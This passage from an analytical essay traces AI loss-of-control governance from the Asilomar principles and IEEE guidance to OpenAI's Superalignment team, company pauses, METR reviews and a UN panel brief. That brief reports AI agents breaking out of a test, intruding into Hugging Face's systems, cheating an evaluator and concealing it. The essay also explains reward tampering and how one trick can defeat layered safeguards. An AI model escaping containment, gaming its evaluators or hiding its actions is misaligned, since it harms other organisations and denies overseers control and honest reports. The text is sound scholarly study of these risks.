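Principle 19, on capability caution, advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on any. This rules out the kind of reassurance the AAAI panel had proposed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as a matter of scientific caution. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, argued instead that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible, since they would lose little if they were wrong. He drew this lesson from cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default.

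Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number. It is the closest of the three to a rule, but it does not name any measures or anyone to check them. The word "designed" also leaves a large loophole, because a company that used an AI system to help build the next one could say that it had designed the system to write software and that the principle did not apply.

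The Asilomar AI principles were not binding. Some 5,720 people signed to show their "support", but the Future of Life Institute had no means of investigating or punishing those who ignored the principles. The biologists' rules of 1975 became effective because the NIH made them a condition of its grants. The institute also gave grants, but the companies building the most capable AI did not need them.

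California's legislature later recited all 23 principles in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). A resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and does not regulate companies.

### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

More than 100 experts wrote the first draft of IEEE's guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). One of its eight committees dealt with the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. That committee's chapter is only seven pages, but it gives more practical advice than the Asilomar principles.

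The committee's main concern was that engineers might be unable to add safety to a highly capable system late in its development. It compared this to the programming language C, whose designers saved memory by marking the end of a text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Careless programs can therefore write past the end of the memory they have set aside, and attackers still exploit this decades later. The committee expected early design choices to affect how hard an AI system would be to align. Systems that people design to be understandable might be fairly easy to align, while those produced by brute-force trial and error, as evolution produced the human brain, might be very hard. It advised research teams to choose a method that would produce a system they could easily align.

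It also asked for systems that are "safe by design", meaning safe without external restraints if everything went to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. It said engineers should still use containers, monitors and tripwires, but only as a backup. Its other recommendations were to make systems corrigible, study their internal reasoning, share safety research openly, and protect researchers who report that their laboratory is falling behind on safety.

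The most useful proposal was for boards of impartial experts to review a project from the start. The research team and the board would agree beforehand on events that would trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. The proposal specifies what a company should watch for and who should respond, which principle 22 does not. However, the committee did not specify the boards' powers, including whether a board could stop a project.

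### The 2019 edition

IEEE invited the public to comment and received more than 200 pages of responses. An outline from Explore AI Ethics (2017) shows that the second draft, in December 2017, still had a chapter on general and superintelligent AI. The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, in 2019, did not include the chapter. In the acknowledgements, IEEE attributed this to "timing reasons" and said it might publish the chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once it had passed review.

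The explanation is plausible, because the chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality were missing for the same reason. Nothing indicates that IEEE rejected the advice. But the chapter had appeared in two drafts over more than two years, so IEEE evidently did not consider it urgent. IEEE's list of focus areas for the successor programme does not include general or superintelligent AI, although IEEE plans work on generative AI under the programme and wants safety built into AI systems from the beginning.

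The rest of the project went further, leading to a series of IEEE standards projects on subjects such as transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. A standard needs requirements that engineers can meet and assessors can check, and nobody could write them for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

### Respectability, researchers and company conduct

The institute did the most to make the subject respectable. In 2009 AAAI's experts had wanted to reassure the public. Six years later the society's president signed a letter asking for safety research and accepted a grant to do some of it. Francesca Rossi, who helped plan the Puerto Rico meeting and also received a grant, was president of AAAI when it published its 2025 study, in which Russell and Conitzer set out the case that people could lose control of AI. This overlap in people suggests that the meetings had some influence, but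 AI also became far more capable over those ten years, which might have changed researchers' minds without any meetings.

There is less evidence that the grants brought new researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, and did not expect to know with confidence how far they had succeeded. One small grant, of $49,310 to AI Impacts, had a clear effect. Together with a smaller gift, it was enough to keep a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). By Ord's reasoning, recruiting people was the right aim in 2015, but nobody seems to have counted how many stayed in the field.

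It is hard to find a decision by an AI company that either document changed. DeepMind had a review board before IEEE's committee recommended one. Companies went on to develop their leading models by training large neural networks, which is closer to trial and error than to the understandable designs the committee preferred.

The institute has since made stronger demands. In 2023 it asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can develop it safely and strong public support for doing so. In February 2026 Tegmark commented on an ultimatum from the US Department of War, saying that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers had to act. His remark is also a fair criticism of the voluntary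 approach the institute took in 2017.

### The donors and the guests

Musk spoke at the Puerto Rico meeting, then paid for most of the research grants that followed, and in December 2015 became a co-founder of OpenAI. He therefore had a personal stake in the field whose risks the grants were meant to study. A review panel chose the projects, and their range, from economics to weapons, gives no obvious sign that he steered the money to his own advantage.

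The ties between Open Philanthropy and the applicants were closer. Its staff came from GiveWell, where Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had become an analyst. Nate Soares, MIRI's director in 2015, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself. In such a small field, a funder could hardly have found knowledgeable advisers with no connection to the applicants, but the connections made it easier for people with similar views to fund each other.

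Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, criticised the Asilomar principles in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. People disagree about what a healthy society is, so they can interpret the principles in many ways. He argued that if companies do not have to reveal what their AI systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to choose a reasonable interpretation and follow it. The principles ask for transparency when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a court's decision, but by then the company has already built and used the system.

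The public had no vote on the principles either, since the institute's meetings were invitation-only. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers in Puerto Rico, told reporters that the institute hoped to involve many kinds of people but wanted to base the process on AI developers' knowledge. Relying on developers is sensible for technical questions, but harder to defend for principles on how to share the wealth from AI or what superintelligence should be for, where they have no special expertise and a good deal to gain.

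IEEE describes its process as open and "bottom up", and anyone could comment on the drafts. Its chapter on superintelligence, though, relied on many of the same people as the Puerto Rico meeting. Richard Mallah, one of the committee's two chairs, had helped to organise that meeting, and much of the work the chapter cites was by people who had attended it.

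## OpenAI's Superalignment team and preparation inside AI companies

AAAI, IEEE and the Future of Life Institute could recommend research on control, but they had no power over the companies that owned the most capable models. In July 2023 one of those companies, OpenAI, announced a Superalignment team to solve the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

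### A plan to automate the research

Leike said in an interview that year that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a great deal of computing power, and have it work on aligning its successors.

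The plan resembles Good's hope that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell its makers how to control it, but OpenAI's researchers would get help from a machine near their own level, whose work they might still be able to check. The plan depends on people aligning that first machine properly and on each generation reliably checking the next. In his commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the "serious firepower" but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. A machine that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable, so the plan might leave less time for that research.

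### Weak supervisors and strong models

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues, appeared in December 2023. It examined whether people could supervise a model that was better than they were at a task. No such model existed for most tasks, so the researchers used a small model in place of human supervisors. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

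GPT-4 did better than its small supervisor, rather than simply copying the small model's mistakes. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the small model's labels, its results on language tasks came close to those of GPT-3.5, a model far stronger than the supervisor. The basic method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to what companies do when they align a model.

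Burns and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with superintelligence was imperfect. A superhuman model might be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out. Still, the experiment gave researchers something they could measure and improve. In 2015, Andrew Ng had said he could not see how to do such work. Few people outside OpenAI could have run the experiment, because it required retraining GPT-4.

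OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers that December. In June 2024, it published the disbanded team's work on reading a model's internal activity, which had identified 16 million recurring patterns inside GPT-4.

### The departures and the missing computing power

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year project. The previous November, Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then publicly regretted it. When he left, he expressed confidence in the company and did not complain about safety. Leike, however, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

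Fortune (2024) reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it in the final year.

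These sources were all anonymous, but their account agrees with what Leike said under his own name. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more. Because the promise had no schedule and no outside party to enforce it, the team could not show in a given quarter that the company had broken it.

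OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to continue similar work. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment at OpenAI, followed in August. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Much of the expertise therefore survived, though it was spread across competing companies. This gives some support to Ord's view that skills are a safer early investment than any particular project.

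### What companies can do that others cannot

Despite this record, companies may still be a good place for the work. They have the models, the computing power to experiment on them, and many of the people who understand them best. They can also change or stop a system without persuading anyone else, whereas Franck's committee had to hope that an official would pass on its report.

AI companies can also act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature from *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

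Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can improve the conduct of its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. The mechanism is plausible, though the evidence for it is his own recollection. He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

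Competition can just as easily discourage safety work. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every leading company invests too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He includes Anthropic, his former employer, and thinks it is partly luck that the company has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

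Commitments also tend to weaken as they become harder to keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, put to Amodei. One is that the third version of the company's safety policy abandons its promise to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He has a point, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But the earlier promise was meant for that situation, and outsiders who had relied on it could do nothing when Anthropic changed it.

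Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools that could slow automated AI development (the use of AI to build better AI) if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Five days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324.

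Senior figures signed too, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why people who run AI companies would ask a government for the means to slow them down. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Joliot-Curie faced much the same choice in 1939, when he feared that someone else would break the pact and take the credit.

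The letter asked for preparation, not a slowdown, which made it easier to sign. OpenAI itself said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz defends the modest request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, arguing that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. This argument for starting early was familiar, but now it came from people who were building AI. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code.

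### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There was also preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, not just before release.

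OpenAI had written most of the framework in December 2023 and now considered the original obsolete for models that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The early work still gave the company a threshold to react to, but the rules had lasted less than three years, which suggests how quickly detailed preparation for AI can go out of date.

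In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused alone for a second time. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

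The company decided when each pause began and when it was safe to resume, and no professional society could have ordered either one. Both pauses came after something had already gone wrong. They show that a company in a close race can stop for a week or two, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for what it would want to know before continuing a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A tester looks for faults and may find none, but a developer who writes a safety case has to give positive reasons for thinking the system is safe.

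The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as an airline manufacturer's, because models show new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company keeps models in closed environments. Once staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, it also guards against misuse by the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

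The most capable models are now trained without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Wiener had warned that an off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. The automatic stop addresses this problem for one easily recognised danger, but it would not help with a model that stayed inside its limits and quietly did its work badly.

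### METR's review of Anthropic

OpenAI's reviews are internal, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of the results. Anthropic has let METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report supports the rating with several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from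 the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

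A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated plan in secret is fairly safe whatever its goals are, but this assurance weakens with every improvement in the model. Safeguards and alignment training could in principle keep working as models improve, but METR found those parts of the argument least convincing. Its agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about the following year's models.

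In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different danger, the risk of AI automating research and development. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on this risk, METR (2026) agreed that it was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. It found that the report's staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

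How much anyone can learn from such reviews depends on what the company lets the reviewers see and publish. For the October review, METR had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

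METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable motive, similar to Szilard's, but it means that other scientists cannot check the conclusion, much as nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

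The reviewers also have ties to the companies they review. Benton announced in September that he was moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR. Someone with his experience is well placed to find weaknesses in a safety argument, and few people gain that experience without working at one of the companies.

### Amodei's proposals

By then Amodei had decided that voluntary steps were not enough. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call.

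Part 2, which he posted on 30 November, outlines legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" on self-improvement, and the pace of the whole field. The legislation would let governments block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

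This last proposal is aimed at Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine immediately designs a better one. A 60-day wait would limit a company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, which would give people some time to examine each model before its successor appeared. However, the rule does not limit how large each step can be, and regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

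Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can pay for auditors and evaluators, and wait months for approval, more easily than a new competitor can, so it may gain from rules that look like a burden. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to the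 September essay. He agreed that competition was dangerous and that regulation could help, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic argues for regulation even though people accuse it of regulatory capture. He defends the company more fully in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints. There he lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for a California safety law that he says Anthropic wanted to be stronger. He accepts that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision, but thinks that together they far outweigh the complaints.

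Sacks's charge fits some of Anthropic's conduct better than the rest. A draft bill that the company shared with Congress would have overridden parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. The November outline, by contrast, would give the government power to block training. The speed limit would also bind the leading company first, although it might protect that company's lead by slowing its competitors too.

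A self-interested proposal can still be good, and OpenAI, a competitor that such rules would restrain, has also asked for mandatory national safety requirements. Sacks and Karpf give a reason for someone else to write the details. Anthropic can say what a model is able to do and how long a proper examination takes, but it should not decide how strong a model must be before the waiting period applies, because that choice determines which of its rivals have to wait.

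## The UN scientific panel and its 2026 brief on loss of control

Amodei's outline would let governments block risky training. A government that used this power would want scientific advice from people who do not work for AI companies. Since 2023, governments have created two international bodies that can give some of this advice. Both assess evidence on many AI topics, including loss of control, and neither can compel anyone to act on its findings.

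### The International AI Safety Report

The first body began at a summit on AI safety that governments held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That month Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the most-cited researchers in AI, became chair of an international scientific report on the subject. According to TIME, the project brought together 75 experts, including an advisory panel that 30 countries, the European Union and the UN had nominated.

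Bengio's group published the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. It treated loss of control as a hypothetical future danger in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, some future systems would need abilities well beyond those of the time that let them undermine human control. They would also have to use those abilities, either because someone had designed them to or because of a technical fault. The experts had seen only modest progress towards such abilities since their interim report of May 2024.

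Experts broadly agreed that the AI of early 2025 could not cause a loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from later that year, quotes and accepts this judgement. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The last two groups could support much of the same research, so experts may disagree less about what to do than about how likely loss of control is.

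The Singapore agenda also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people hand over more and more decisions. Passive loss would be harder to notice because it need not involve any single event that someone could investigate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording covers both the bounded and the strict losses that Stix and colleagues distinguish. Experts still disagreed about how likely and how severe the danger was, which the report attributes to differing views on how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. Researchers can partly investigate AI's behavior by testing current systems, but judgments about its future capabilities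 and deployment depend on forecasts of technology and business.

Both editions warned that managing a loss of control could take substantial preparation, despite the uncertainty. I. J. Good made much the same argument in 1970, but without any government's backing.

Bengio's group has had trouble keeping up with AI. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the group issued an interim update in October 2025, between its two annual editions, and argued that the field was advancing far too fast.

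### A panel for every government

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of 26 August 2025. The resolution built on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement UN members adopted in September 2024. In a September 2025 speech, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described a system with three pillars: policy, science and capacity. Governments would discuss policy at a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the panel would give them the science.

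The UN set up a second body mainly because most countries had no part in the first. Only 30 countries had nominated advisers to Bengio's report, while the UN has 193 members. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

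Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that the UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. They first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. His double role gives the two bodies continuity, but it makes them less useful as checks on each other.

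The panel produces annual reports, and shorter "thematic briefs" when new issues arise. Its mandate is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe what a safeguard would probably do but cannot tell governments to adopt it. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide, calls the role scientific rather than regulatory. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, including Wiener's most serious example, a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons.

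SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that the panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but nobody at the UN reviews or approves the AI panel's findings. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work. Without government approval, the panel can publish faster and its findings are harder to weaken, but governments can more easily disown them later. Oweke wrote that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and the UN has given priority to credibility.

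### The first report

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. In the report, the panel describes its task as recording what scientists disagree about as well as what they agree on. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the safety of children, and the panel planned to update it during the year.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) gives the panel's view that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may lose the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. The panel's report, which is written for every government in the world, is describing Collingridge's dilemma.

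Bengio said when the report came out that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The press concentrated on this point, as in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The statement is weaker than it sounds, because the lack of a guarantee does not show how likely a catastrophe is, and scientists could not give such a guarantee for some other technologies either. Guterres had said in February that he wanted "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, but even an accurate warning can easily add to the fear if it gives no probability.

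### The Hugging Face incident and three conditions

The panel issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief is about an incident at OpenAI that also affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into parts of both companies' systems while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

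The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and wider research. It could not have demanded evidence from either company.

Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Although the agents were still in training and testing and no customer was using them, Hugging Face's systems and the intrusion were real. Seven months earlier, in February, Bengio's other group had still called loss-of-control scenarios "hypothesised", though it meant losses much more severe than this one.

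The 2025 safety report had named only abilities and their use, which roughly correspond to the first two conditions. The third is the easiest for a company to change. If a loss of control needs all three, removing any one would prevent it, and a company with excellent security could safely run a badly aligned agent, but the conditions are connected. According to the brief, greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions. An environment that contains this year's agent may therefore fail to contain a more capable one next year.

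The brief also explains how training can produce misaligned goals. One way is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps the dirt it has collected. Another is reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the scoring itself. Wiener's war-gaming machine could have engaged in reward hacking, but he did not consider that a machine might change the rules for awarding points.

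### Inferences and refusals

The panel draws two lessons of different weight. The first, which it calls the "default interpretation", is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not improving as fast as the systems they are meant to contain. If that explanation were complete, the remedy would be ordinary security work. OpenAI has since tightened its own procedures.

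The second lesson worries the panel more. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Engineers usually design safeguards against accidents or human attackers, and they do not yet know whether today's safeguards will contain a system that can understand and plan around them. The panel therefore warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents.

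This reasoning is sound, but one incident cannot establish the press release's further claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel can fairly reply that the incident was not isolated. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention many other cases involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack on a software repository, as well as incidents at Anthropic. Repeated failures at two companies are a serious pattern, but they are weaker evidence about safeguards in general because those companies were deliberately testing very capable agents on hacking.

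The panel argues more convincingly that one company's faulty agent can do damage at other companies and in other countries, and that nobody working alone, not even a government, hears of enough incidents to spot each new kind of failure. A company can repair its own systems after an incident, but it cannot see its rivals' near misses. In the panel's view, AI safety may now concern the collective security of countries as well as the management of each company.

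The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. The AAAI panel in 2009 also had no estimate, but it proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The UN panel's position is more consistent, though it gives governments little help with timing. Its brief describes the danger as credible without indicating whether they should prepare for 2028 or 2045.

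### Borrowing from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel who works on AI engineering and safety, said that "we are not starting from zero". Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. The brief reviews such practices, including those used in nuclear power, as options but does not recommend any.

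Aviation is the obvious model for incident reporting. Pilots report near misses as well as crashes, so investigators can find a fault that no single airline would notice and correct it before it kills anyone. A similar system for AI would address the panel's worry that nobody sees enough incidents. But companies can report only what they detect. Because these agents tried to hide their cheating, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft, companies would probably miss some of the most important cases.

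A company generally cannot sell a new drug until an independent regulator has examined the evidence. METR scrutinizes AI companies in a similar way, but only with their permission, and it cannot keep a model off the market.

The third practice, which engineers call defence in depth, is to use several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. If a system has three safeguards that each fail once in ten attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand attempts. But if an agent discovers a single trick that defeats all three, the combined risk goes back to about one in ten. Cybersecurity, whose record is far from perfect, is the closest of these comparisons because human hackers look for such tricks, while bad weather and metal fatigue do not.

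Lu accepts that existing practices may not be enough. She wants "system-level assurance", meaning evidence about both the AI and everything around it, and protections that keep working as agents improve. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports her caution, since regulators did worse with harms that came about in new ways.

### Corporate failure or misalignment

Two weeks after the brief appeared, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the incident. They object to the brief's choice of case, its description of that case, the remedies it considers, and the panel's "structural opacity."

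They ask why the panel chose to study this incident first. They think the choice assumes that something about agents caused the trouble, while they see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. In their view, by treating agents as a new kind of danger, the panel overlooks who built and ran the system, and what incentive those people had to do the security work properly.

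Tucker and his colleagues also say that technically nothing malfunctioned. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. This explains the incident well and is consistent with the panel's diagnosis. Wiener's bottle factory also works exactly as its owner programmed it. A system that pursues the goal it was given by means its makers would have forbidden is close to what most researchers call misaligned. The two sides agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about whom to hold responsible and how to prevent a repeat.

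Their complaint about language is stronger. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues point out that the brief elsewhere compares an agent's written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology, and describes agents as willingly giving up their reward for the benefit of the group. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, so readers should not treat it as a record of intentions. The press release, which far more people will read than the brief, claims that agents "knowingly violate safety instructions" and omits the note. Still, if an agent's behaviour misleads the people who monitor it, they will have trouble stopping it whether or not it has a mind or intends to mislead them.

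The critics would rather hold companies liable. They consider talk of human extinction scientifically contested, and unnecessary because corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act. They also suspect that companies present testing failures as startling machine behaviour to make their models look powerful. Companies may be tempted to do this, but these incidents also brought OpenAI bad publicity and contributed to its decision to pause some training in August.

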